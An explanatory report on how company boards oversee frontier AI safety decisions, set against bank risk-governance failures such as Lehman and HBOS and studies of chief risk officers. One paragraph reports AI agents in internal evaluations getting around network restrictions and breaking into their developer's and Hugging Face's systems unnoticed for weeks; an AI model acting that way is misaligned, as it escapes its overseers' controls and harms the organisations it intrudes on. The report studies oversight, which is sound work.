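# Board Oversight of AI Safety Decisions and the Independence of Safety Advisory Groups

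## What a board can decide about a technical risk

Board oversight of AI safety decisions means that a company's directors review, and sometimes overturn, management's judgment that an AI model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. These companies develop frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The people who build a model often also test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and executives usually decide how to respond to the results. The board is legally responsible for the company, appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and oversees management. Company law gives the board ample power to stop a release, but it is harder to know when to use it.

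### Shareholders, board, committees and management

According to a casebook on OpenCasebook, a collection of free law textbooks, shareholders have no right to manage a company's business from day to day; only the board has that authority. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, this rule is in section 141 of the state's *General Corporation Law*, and every other state has an equivalent. Shareholders do control who sits on the board. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, subject to some exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders normally need cause. If one class of shares elects a director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. Shareholders also vote on certain major transactions, such as most mergers, but not on whether to release a product.

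The board hires executives and lets them run the company. It can also set up committees of one or more directors, and under section 141 a committee can exercise almost any power of the full board, except changing the bylaws and approving matters that need a shareholder vote. A board could therefore give a safety committee the power to block a model, or create one that only hears a quarterly briefing. Both committees might have the same name, and only the board's resolution or the bylaws would show what powers each has.

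Founders can change much of this in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document. They can assign board powers to other people, let holders of one class of shares elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. AI developers have used this freedom. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and a trust elects directors at Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

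Courts rarely interfere with a board's decision. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account of its corporate law, explains that under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most directors have no conflicting interest and they act in good faith and with due care. The rule protects directors whether they approve a risky release or turn down a profitable one.

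Directors, however, owe their loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. They must keep the company within the law and make a good-faith effort to monitor whether managers comply (the basis of the duty of oversight, discussed below). Within those limits, they must seek the lawful and ethical course that best serves stockholders, and they consider harm to outsiders mainly for what it might cost the company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore weigh harm to outsiders for its own sake, but PBC status doesn't make them better informed about the risk.

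### Where the decision on a model falls

Most large developers describe how they make these choices in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine include conditions for halting a deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

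The decision comes up at several points in a model's life, including training, because a dangerous model can do harm before release, for example if thieves copy it from a poorly secured server. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework also covers some AI agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a large step up in capability.

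At most companies, management makes the final decision, according to the passages quoted in METR's comparison. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, approve or reject a recommendation to deploy. At Meta, a "leadership team" does so. The chief executive of Cohere, which sells models to businesses, delegates the authority to the chief scientist. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee instead makes the final decision on risks that a working group refers to it.

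*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for setting out how they reach a go or no-go decision, but nine earned 10% or less for oversight by a board-level risk committee. The paper also found that most frameworks don't make clear who holds the final decision or a veto. The scores are based on what companies had published, so a company with strong internal practice but little published detail would score badly.

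A veto is the power to stop a decision without having to persuade anyone, whereas an adviser must persuade the decision-maker. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on who controls frontier AI, illustrates the veto with a rocket launch, where the controllers at every station answer in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket on the pad. OpenAI's framework includes both advice and a veto. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that reviews evidence about capabilities and safeguards, makes recommendations to management, but management can decide without it. The board can reverse management's decision.

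Even a board that can veto a release acts only at the end of a long series of decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that hundreds of smaller choices may come first, including which evaluations to run, which training environments to filter and which incidents to class as minor. Employees make those choices, and they may have largely determined the outcome by the time the directors consider a release.

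### Why the seller should not be the only judge

In an invented example, a company can earn $2bn by releasing a model, but there is a 1% chance that the release causes $500bn of harm. The company can lose at most $50bn of that, because that is all it has. The remaining $450bn falls on other people.

The company's expected loss is 1% of $50bn, or $0.5bn, so it expects a net gain of $1.5bn. If all the harm is counted, the expected loss is 1% of $500bn, or $5bn, and the expected result is a net loss of $3bn. An honest executive who works only for the shareholders would release the model and could justify the decision with the first calculation.

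The result depends heavily on the probability:

| Chance of the harm | Expected result for the company | Expected result counting all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | +$1.85bn | +$0.5bn |
| 1% | +$1.5bn | −$3bn |
| 5% | −$0.5bn | −$23bn |

If the risk is below 0.4%, releasing the model benefits both the company and everyone taken together. If it is above 4%, the company would hold the model back out of self-interest. Between those two figures, a release benefits the company but leaves everyone together worse off, and the company would still release the model however carefully it weighed its own interests.

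The example assumes that users gain nothing from the model. If they gained more than $3bn, the release at 1% would be worth making. It also ignores competitors, who might release something similar the following month. These omissions are reasons for someone to consider all the effects of a release, but the person who collects the $2bn is poorly placed to do so.

One remedy is to appoint independent directors, who are not employees and have no business ties likely to sway their judgment. But independent directors can still own shares, and one who owned 1% of the company in the example would expect to gain $15m from voting yes. The Delaware rules on conflicts of interest would not normally apply to that vote. They cover transactions between a company and its own directors or officers, or businesses in which those people have an interest, and here the director profits only as every other shareholder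 does. A company that wants directors with nothing to gain from a release has to make that a criterion when choosing them.

### What part-time directors can know

The most independent directors also know the least about the business. In the invented example, the 1% figure came from the staff, not the board. If the staff had reported 0.3% instead, even a board of entirely public-spirited directors with a full veto would have approved a release with an expected loss of $3bn.

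*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how a board can lack the facts it needs to judge a risk. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely for information on the executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The board is responsible, but the executives who act for it have the information. The problem starts below the executives, among researchers and engineers, who have strong incentives to release a model and so may play down a worrying test result, perhaps without noticing. A pause is very expensive, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

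Sometimes the staff do not know either, because nobody can test for every relevant capability and some come to light long after release. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A report to the board in June therefore could not have explained it.

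The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from outside experts chosen with reasonable care. According to the state's own account, directors should still read management's material critically. But they are liable for carelessness only if it amounts to gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can spare them from paying damages. Because the law puts little pressure on boards to get better information, a board that wants it has to seek it on its own initiative.

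Other industries, banking above all, organise the flow of information through three lines of defence, in which one group takes risks, a second monitors and challenges them, and a third audits both. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applied the scheme to AI companies, where it was not always clear whether managing risk was the job of the researchers and engineers or of someone else. The first line is the people who train a model and bring it to market. The second line is specialists in risk and safety. Many companies put them under a chief risk officer, an executive who measures and challenges the company's risks but does not run the business that takes them. The third line is internal audit, whose employees check whether risk controls work and report to the board instead of to management.

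A chief risk officer and an internal auditor give the board different things. In the invented example, the chief risk officer would report the 1%. The auditor would report that the team had arrived at it by testing the model for two days with an outdated method, and that the board should not lean on it. (The detailed case for internal audit at AI developers comes later, with the practice of the companies that lack it.)

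The lines also differ in how independent they are of the chief executive. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that maintains the best-known version of the scheme, held in its long-standing position paper that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The head of internal audit, by contrast, answers to the board, which hires and fires the auditor and can meet them without managers present. The IIA replaced that paper in July 2026, but Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure survived. By this standard, a safety team inside an AI company is part of management, however frank its members are, and they work for the person they have to contradict.

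### Four questions for every case

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an AI system requires identifiable people with information, authority, independence and time. The cases in the following sections, from banks and an ice cream maker to the AI developers themselves, face a similar test in four questions:

1. Who judges the risk, and with what expertise? A director need not be able to run an evaluation. Someone in the room must be able to see, however, that a test which found nothing may have been a weak test.

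2. Who can appoint and dismiss the judges? If the chief executive can remove the head of a safety group, each objection puts that person's job at stake. Directors are in a similar position towards whoever elects them, and a nominally independent board may not outlast a serious quarrel with its shareholders.

3. What do they learn, and from whom? It matters whether the judges see the test results or management's summary of them. It matters too whether a worried employee or an auditor can reach them directly, and whether the material arrives before the decision.

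4. What can they stop? The power might cover a release only, or also training and internal use. It has to work in time, because some releases are irreversible: once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it run, nobody can call the copies back. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim and not a fact. They do not ask for a high count of stops, either. The figure they consider most telling is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, before anyone needed to stop anything.

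## Bank boards before 2008 and the rules written afterwards

Large banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with written risk limits, specialist risk staff and board committees, yet several failed or needed a government rescue. Official inquiries later used emails, minutes and interviews to reconstruct what directors had known. Regulators then wrote rules on who chairs a bank's risk committee, whom the chief risk officer reports to and who may dismiss that officer.

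### Lehman Brothers raises its limits

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed the largest bankruptcy case ever on 15 September 2008, and the court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to examine why the bank had failed. In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010), Valukas said that Lehman had adequate procedures for governing risk. Its models measured risk accurately, and staff reported breaches of risk limits to senior managers and the board. But when a deal that looked profitable would break a limit, management repeatedly ignored the limit or raised it.

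Lehman's most important limit was on its "risk appetite", the amount it was prepared to lose in a year from market movements, defaults and one-off events while still making an acceptable profit. Staff calculated every day how much of the limit the bank's positions used up. Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the firm-wide limit was a "binding constraint" that it could not exceed under any circumstances.

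In 2006 Lehman, which had mostly bought mortgages and loans to sell them on, began to keep commercial property, loans to heavily indebted companies and private equity stakes on its own books. These assets are hard to sell in a downturn. At the end of the year management raised the firm-wide risk limit from $2.3bn to $3.3bn to make room for them. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, had argued for $2.6bn or $2.7bn. Lehman also changed how it calculated the limit, and the old method would have produced a figure several hundred million dollars lower. Within a few months the bank had used up the new limit.

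In May 2007 Lehman committed itself to a joint purchase of Archstone, which owned more than 88,000 apartments, for about $22bn. The riskiest part was $2.3bn of "bridge equity", an ownership stake that Lehman planned to resell quickly. The executive committee made the deal's sponsor find a partner to share the cost, but risk managers told the examiner that they had very little say. Nobody calculated the effect on the risk limit in advance, although the size of the deal made a breach obvious. Staff then left the stake out of the daily figures until August. Once they included it, Lehman was over its limit, and in October it was more than 20% over. Management made some efforts to cut risk, but it ended the breach by raising the limit again, to $4bn by December.

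Two other controls failed in the same period. Lehman had a limit on the size of any single transaction, but management decided in late 2006 to disregard it because the bank had lost profitable business as a result. By July 2007 the bank had committed to about 30 deals that exceeded the limit. Lehman also ran stress tests, which estimate the losses in an extreme event such as a stock market crash, but it excluded commercial property and private equity from them. Risk staff added these assets in experimental tests in 2008, which raised the estimated loss from $2bn to $9.4bn in one test and from $2.5bn to $13.4bn in another, but the results never reached senior management.

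Lehman's risk department had about 450 specialists by 2008, according to the *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), and many in the industry thought it was among the best. But Lehman had no head of market risk throughout 2007 and 2008, and the top credit risk post was empty for ten months before June 2007. In 2006 and 2007 the department reported to the head of a business line, although SEC rules called for an independent risk function.

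Antoncic lost her post in 2007. Press reports before the bankruptcy attributed this to her opposition to the firm's growing holdings of risky assets. *Lehman's Worst Offense*, an article by the training company Financial Training Partners, adds that the chief financial officer took over her post with no experience of risk management. Two weeks before the bankruptcy, the head of credit risk wrote to her successor that the risk function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm".

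### What Lehman's directors knew

Management told Lehman's outside directors more than once that the firm was taking more risk to grow and had exceeded its overall risk limit. Valukas found that managers discussed the risk appetite figures at every meeting of the board's Finance and Risk Committee between 2006 and 2008, although the committee met only twice in 2007.

Managers kept some important details from the board, including how far and for how long the firm had been over its limit and what the stress tests left out. Directors told the examiner that they would have liked to hear more about such matters if they were serious and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted on them. Fuller reports might have changed little, because the board had agreed to the growth strategy. The examiner found no viable legal claim against the directors over risk, partly because the company had set the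 limits itself and no one was legally required to keep to them.

Lehman's directors also did not get information they had asked for. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president, complained to management about the bank's accounts. The board's audit committee told Ernst & Young, the outside auditor, to report every allegation he made. On 12 June Lee told the auditors that Lehman was moving $50bn of assets off its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which made its debts look smaller. The auditors met the committee the next day but did not mention this.

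The same thing happened with cash. On 10 September Lehman announced that it could draw on about $41bn at short notice. Valukas found that by 12 September it could quickly turn less than $2bn of that into cash, because the banks that processed its trades held most of the rest as collateral. *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the directors learned that $17bn had gone to JPMorgan at the meeting where they voted for bankruptcy.

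The SEC received Lehman's risk figures every month and knew that the bank was exceeding its risk limits. It asked only whether staff had reported this to the right people inside the bank. They had, and Lehman continued to exceed the limits.

### HBOS and its head of regulatory risk

HBOS, formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, was one of Britain's largest lenders. It needed a government rescue in 2008, and a rival, Lloyds TSB, took it over. *Case study*, a summary by the law firm Bright Law, puts the public money invested in the combined group at £20.5bn.

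A commission of members of both houses of Parliament investigated the collapse of HBOS. Its report, *An accident waiting to happen* (Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, 2013), concluded that bad loans would probably have made the bank insolvent even without the financial crisis. The commission laid the main responsibility on the chairman, Dennis Stevenson, and two former chief executives, James Crosby and Andy Hornby (The Irish Times, *MPs urge executive bans for HBOS failure*). Its verdict on the board, quoted in the legal blog Corporate Law and Governance (2013), was "a model of self-delusion, of the triumph of process over purpose".

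*The failure of HBOS plc*, a later inquiry by Britain's two financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, describes a capable board that lacked experience and knowledge of banking. It also finds fault with the bank's risk specialists and internal auditors, its second and third lines of defence. Unlike Lehman's directors, who had at least been told about the risk they approved, HBOS's directors were poorly equipped to recognise one.

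Paul Moore, head of group regulatory risk at HBOS from 2002, wrote in a February 2009 memo to a parliamentary committee that he had told the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its culture discouraged challenge. Kamakura's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* reprints the memo. Moore's job was to check that executives obeyed the financial regulator's rules, but he reported to one of those executives, the chief financial officer. The trade magazine StrategicRisk quotes him comparing the job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker".

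According to The Herald's *HBOS whistleblower hits back*, Moore maintains that Crosby personally fired him in November 2004, after Moore presented critical research to the board and its audit committee. (Other accounts date his departure to 2005.) Crosby told Parliament that the bank had made Moore's job redundant. Moore replied that this was impossible because the regulator required every bank to fill the role. HBOS also said KPMG had investigated his allegations and found no merit in them, but KPMG was the bank's own auditor.

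The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, rejected Moore's claims too, according to The Independent. Crosby was by then the FSA's deputy chairman. Another Risk.net article, *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, reported that he resigned the day after the parliamentary hearing.

Nobody has settled why Moore lost his job. He had specialised in compliance, whereas the losses that would have bankrupted the bank came from its corporate, international and treasury divisions. His case is therefore better evidence that a risk officer was vulnerable to dismissal than that Moore foresaw the collapse. If his account is right, the chief executive could remove the person warning the board that the chief executive's strategy was dangerous.

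### What the better-prepared banks did differently

Some banks anticipated the losses. In late 2007 seven supervisory agencies from five countries, including the SEC and the FSA, compared how large financial firms had managed the first months of the crisis. They published the results in March 2008 as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence*.

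The firms that did best shared information more freely across the company. Their senior managers spotted the main dangers as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge assets while this was still affordable. They also valued complex assets themselves instead of relying on credit ratings, and some sold a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices* also reports that these firms controlled their cash, capital and balance sheets more closely and had more informative risk reports.

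Most of this concerns how managers behave, and a regulator can much more easily order a bank to set up a committee than order its managers to share bad news. The evidence was also limited and early. The CFO's *Stress test*, an article in a finance magazine, notes that the supervisors studied only 11 firms, and they finished six months before Lehman collapsed.

### The reforms as mechanisms

The British government asked Sir David Walker, a former banker and regulator, to review how banks were governed. The Walker Review (2009) recommended that the largest banks set up a board risk committee separate from the audit committee, and that non-executive directors of major banks spend at least 30 to 36 days a year in the role. It also recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer, which was Walker's most direct protection for someone in Moore's position.

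Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, required large listed banks to have a risk committee with at least one expert in risk management. Congress originally applied this to banks with $10bn or more in assets and raised the threshold to $50bn in 2018. The Federal Reserve set out the detailed requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*.

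Section 252.33 of Regulation YY, which covers the larger banks, requires the risk committee to work only on risk, report directly to the full board, and receive reports from the chief risk officer at least every quarter (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). Lehman had one committee for both finance and risk, and it met twice a year.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires the committee's chair to be an independent director who has not worked for the bank in the previous three years and is not a close relative of anyone who has recently been one of its executive officers. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. That member need not be the chair, so the committee's most independent member and its most expert member may be different people.

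The chief risk officer reports to both the risk committee and the chief executive, so the officer can take concerns to the committee if the chief executive doesn't want to listen. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019), in a parallel section for smaller banks, also requires the officer's pay to be consistent with an objective assessment of risk. If a risk officer's bonus rose with the property division's profits, for example, the officer would lose money by objecting to a property deal. But Regulation YY has no rule on who may dismiss the officer.

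The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, went further in its 2014 "heightened standards". Under these guidelines, the board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive (the OCC's term for the chief risk officer). The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, adopted similar protections in its 2015 corporate governance principles. It added that a bank should publicly announce when a chief risk officer leaves the post and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The Basel principles have no legal force until national authorities adopt them, and Walker's proposals were also only recommendations.

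| | Walker Review (2009) | Regulation YY | OCC standards (2014) | Basel principles (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the risk committee | Non-executive director | Independent director, not an employee in the past three years | No specific rule | Independent director who does not chair the board or another committee |
| Expertise | Financial experience among the non-executives | At least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm | No specific rule | Members with experience of risk management |
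| Risk officer reports to | Risk committee, and the chief executive or finance director | Risk committee and chief executive | Chief executive, with unrestricted access to the board | Board or risk committee |
| Dismissal of the officer | Needs the board's agreement | No rule | Needs approval by the board or risk committee | Needs approval by the board or risk committee, and the bank announces it |
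| Pay of the officer | Needs approval by the chair of the board or of its pay committee | Must be consistent with objective assessment | Needs approval by the board or risk committee | Needs approval by the board or risk committee |

### Escalation and veto

These protections make it safer for a risk officer to object, but neither Regulation YY nor the OCC's standards let the officer stop a transaction. The officer has a right, and sometimes a duty, to escalate a disagreement to someone more senior. The OCC's standards require risk staff to tell the board or its risk committee when their view of a significant risk differs from the chief executive's.

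Suppose a bank's chief executive wants to buy a $2bn property portfolio and the chief risk officer thinks it too dangerous. An officer with a right to escalate can put the case to the risk committee, but the purchase goes ahead unless the directors act. An officer with a veto can stop the purchase unless someone with the authority overrules the decision. The difference matters most when the directors are busy, unsure or inclined to trust the chief executive.

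At Lehman, escalation largely worked but did not prevent the losses. The board learned of the breaches, but its members supported the strategy behind them. If the OCC's standards had applied, the directors would have had to approve Antoncic's removal and would have heard about her disagreements with management. They might still have approved both her removal and the Archstone deal.

A veto has drawbacks too. A risk officer who can block deals shares responsibility for the bank's results and may be pressured to trade one approval for another. The officer also becomes a less detached judge of the risks the bank already holds.

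A numerical limit can act as a veto without relying on one person's courage, because a deal that would break it stops automatically. But this works only if the people who want the deal cannot change the limit, and Lehman's executives could and did change theirs. The OCC addresses this by having the board or its risk committee approve the bank's overall statement of risk appetite at least once a year. According to Chambers' *Banking Regulation 2025* (2025), a legal guide, the chief risk officer at a bank under Regulation YY oversees how the firm sets and monitors its limits. In both schemes, directors still have the final word and can raise a limit if management persuades them.

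### Loosening the rules in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the minimum asset size for banks covered by its heightened standards from $50bn to $700bn. The number of banks covered would fall from 38 to eight, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight*. Mondaq's *OCC proposes higher threshold for applying heightened standards* gives a drop from 31 to five, counting organisations instead of individual banks. The OCC took comments until 2 March 2026.

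The agency argued that the standards were too burdensome for midsize banks. American Banker's *OCC moves to limit toughest standards to megabanks* reported that the agency expected the exempted banks to design risk frameworks voluntarily. The agency also kept the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank whose business was unusually complex. For most of the 38, however, the proposal would remove the only American rule described here that requires a board to approve the dismissal of its chief risk officer. A bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209bn in assets shortly before it failed in 2023, would be far below the new threshold.

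The proposal would not change the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY. In February 2026 the regulation still required the chief risk officer to report to both the risk committee and the chief executive. In August 2026 the eCFR's *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* still applied the risk committee rule to foreign banks with as little as $50bn in assets.

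## Whether independent risk officers made banks safer

The rules written after 2008 were based on the assumption that a bank would take fewer dangerous risks if its chief risk officer had high rank and could go straight to the board. Economists could test this using the crisis, because banks had organised risk management in different ways before 2007 and then suffered very unequal losses. Banks with strong risk departments generally did better, but banks whose boards looked good by formal criteria often did worse.

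### Banks with stronger risk departments

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US bank holding companies that together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They used public filings to score the strength of each company's risk management every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components cover whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer, whether that person was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two cover whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

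Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in each year, or about 12 days. For the typical bank, losses on those days averaged 4.7% a day.

A bank that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. (One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average bank and one that scores higher than five-sixths of the others.) From 1995 to 2010, tail risk was 5.4% lower when banks were compared with each other and 13.2% lower when each bank was compared with itself in other years. Those reductions amount to losses about 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points smaller on a typical bad day, which is a real but modest difference.

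The study measured the risk officer's standing mainly by rank and pay. Its score did not include whom the officer reported to or who could dismiss the officer, so the study did not test the protections that Walker and the OCC proposed. The share of companies with a risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, so by then having one no longer distinguished one bank from another.

When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the risk committee, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to the committee's quality, while the higher profits were linked mainly to the officer's pay. Over the longer period, neither measure was significantly linked to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself at different times. The study therefore supports strengthening the officer and the committee together more than strengthening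 either alone.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether risk officers' reporting lines were related to bank performance. They began with 372 US banks and found enough detail on reporting lines for 85, mostly the larger ones. They compared each bank's reporting lines in 2006 with its share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

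An investor who put $100 into the average one of the 85 banks had about $74 left at the end. Other things being equal, the investor had about $24 more if the risk officer reported to the board and about $28 less if the officer reported to the chief executive. Return on equity, a measure of profit, showed the same pattern. Having the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference.

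These effects are very large, but they come from very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the result. The study also can't show which relationship would prevail when an officer reports to both, as Regulation YY requires.

Risk committees did less well, as banks that had one performed worse unless it met often. In the main regression, having a committee was associated with a return about 31 percentage points lower, and each meeting per year with a return about 5 points higher. A committee would therefore have had to meet six or seven times a year to make up the difference, but the average committee in the study met about four times. This rough calculation suggests that a rule requiring a committee achieves little by itself.

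### Why a cautious bank may choose a strong risk officer

Suppose one bank's managers dislike risk. They make safe loans and hire a senior risk officer because they want to hear about problems early. Another bank's managers want to grow quickly, so they make riskier loans and hire a risk officer who will not object. The first bank does better in a crisis, but its loans might have been just as safe without the officer. If a regulator made the second bank hire the same officer, its managers could still ignore the officer's advice.

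Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this explanation in the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks that suffered badly that year did not respond by strengthening their controls more than other banks did, and their risk management was weaker than other banks' in the following years. This suggests that attitudes to risk persisted and that the choice of risk officer reflected them.

Banks that take more risk can also build stronger risk departments because they need them more. Banks with large derivatives businesses and thinner capital tended to score higher on the index. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a culture of caution. It doesn't separate the risk officer's effect from that of a new chief executive who both cuts risk and promotes the risk officer.

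Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this with an instrumental variable, something that affects the strength of a bank's risk management but has no other connection with its later risk. They used the average increase between 1998 and 2000 in the scores of other banks of similar size. Their results held up. But a 1999 law allowed banks into new kinds of business, and its effects may have varied with bank size. If so, the instrument could be linked to later risk for reasons unrelated to risk officers. Aebi and colleagues concluded that no valid instrument existed for their question.

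A rule that forces banks to change would be a better experiment, because the banks do not choose the change themselves. The Dodd-Frank Act was a weak experiment, since most of the banks it required to have a risk committee already had one. In *Risk governance*, Gontarek and Belghitar (2018) studied how US banks adopted heightened standards after regulators intervened, and found a strong association between boards' practices on risk appetite and both tail risk and performance. This is encouraging for the reforms, but it does not show that the practices caused the differences in risk or performance.

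### Directors who understood finance

Before the financial crisis, bank boards had many independent directors, but few of them knew finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, examined whether more expertise would have helped. Their 2010 working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, covers 193 to 322 US financial firms a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1bn in assets. The share of independent directors with financial expertise rose from 22% to 27% over the period, and more than a fifth of the firms had no independent director with such expertise. JPMorgan Chase had two financial experts among its 12 independent directors at the start of the crisis.

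Banks with more financial experts took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it. In the 2010 paper, an increase of one standard deviation in expertise was associated with a further 5% fall in share prices, when the average fall was 40%. After adjustments for property lending, mortgage securities and funding, the link disappeared for the full sample but remained for the larger banks. Large banks with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses.

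One possible reason is that the experts understood how shareholders profit from risk. Suppose a bank has $5 of shareholders' money and $95 of deposits and other debt, and it makes a bet with an equal chance of gaining or losing $10. The shareholders gain $10 if the bet succeeds but lose only their $5 if it fails, and depositors, other lenders or the government bear the other $5. On average, the shareholders gain $2.50 from a bet with an average return of zero. An expert loyal to shareholders might recommend the bet, while a director who did not understand it might hesitate.

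Familiarity could have the same effect, since someone who has worked with complex securities may be more comfortable buying them, whether or not the price is right. Banks already inclined to take risks may also have recruited financiers to their boards. Minton and colleagues (2011) found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp their plans, but they could not rule out that an unobserved taste for risk led banks both to appoint experts and to take larger risks.

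The definition of an expert also matters. Minton and colleagues counted accountants, finance professors, hedge fund managers and finance executives from other industries as experts, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. They noted that Fernandes and Fich, whose 2009 study measured directors' years of banking experience, reached very different results. Mateus studied 72 listed European banks and found that those that performed better in the crisis had more banking experts on their supervisory boards. Experience of running a bank may help where general financial knowledge does not, though the studies also cover different banks.

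The shortage of banking experience continued after the crisis. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) studied banks in 90 countries from 2000 to 2020 and found that directors were highly independent but had limited banking experience.

### Boards that served their shareholders

*The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), by Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. The average bank in their sample of 164 lost about 51%, according to Aebi and colleagues. Banks did significantly worse if their boards scored higher on a commercial rating of how closely they followed the practices shareholders usually favour. These banks had not been less risky before the crisis. In lecture slides, Stulz (2012) added that they were closer to default in 2006 and that there is no theoretical reason to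 expect better-governed banks to take less risk.

Beltratti and Stulz interpret this as the result of boards pressing managers to create value for shareholders. Managers did so by taking risks that were reasonable given how the market rewarded them before the crisis, but that turned out badly. This evidence is also only a correlation, since countries regulate banks differently and banks with shareholder-friendly boards may have differed in other ways. But it counts against the assumption that making a board more accountable to shareholders also makes a bank safer. *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015), a review of this research, starts from the more common view that failures of governance and risk management were key causes of the crisis. The two views are compatible if good governance means something different for shareholders than for everyone else.

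Share returns are in any case an imperfect measure of safety. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Erkens, Hung and Matos of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, in which firms with more independent boards had worse returns in the crisis. Those boards had raised more new capital, which diluted existing shareholders but protected the firms' lenders. A study that measures only share returns would count this as a failure, although it is what a regulator would want an independent board to do. (Another study that Aebi and colleagues cite, of about 300 US banks, found that independent boards went with better returns.)

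### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5bn when one client, Archegos Capital Management, collapsed. The bank had earned less than $20m from Archegos in 2020. Archegos, which managed the private fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, had made huge bets on a handful of companies through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. Credit Suisse held far too little collateral, known as margin, to protect itself if Archegos could not pay.

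Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and published the firm's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* in July 2021. The investigators found no fraud by the bank's staff and concluded that the bank had risk controls. It had limits on its exposure to Archegos, systems that showed when the client exceeded them, and risk specialists who saw the results. Its contract also allowed it to demand more margin at short notice. Archegos exceeded its limits repeatedly from 2020.

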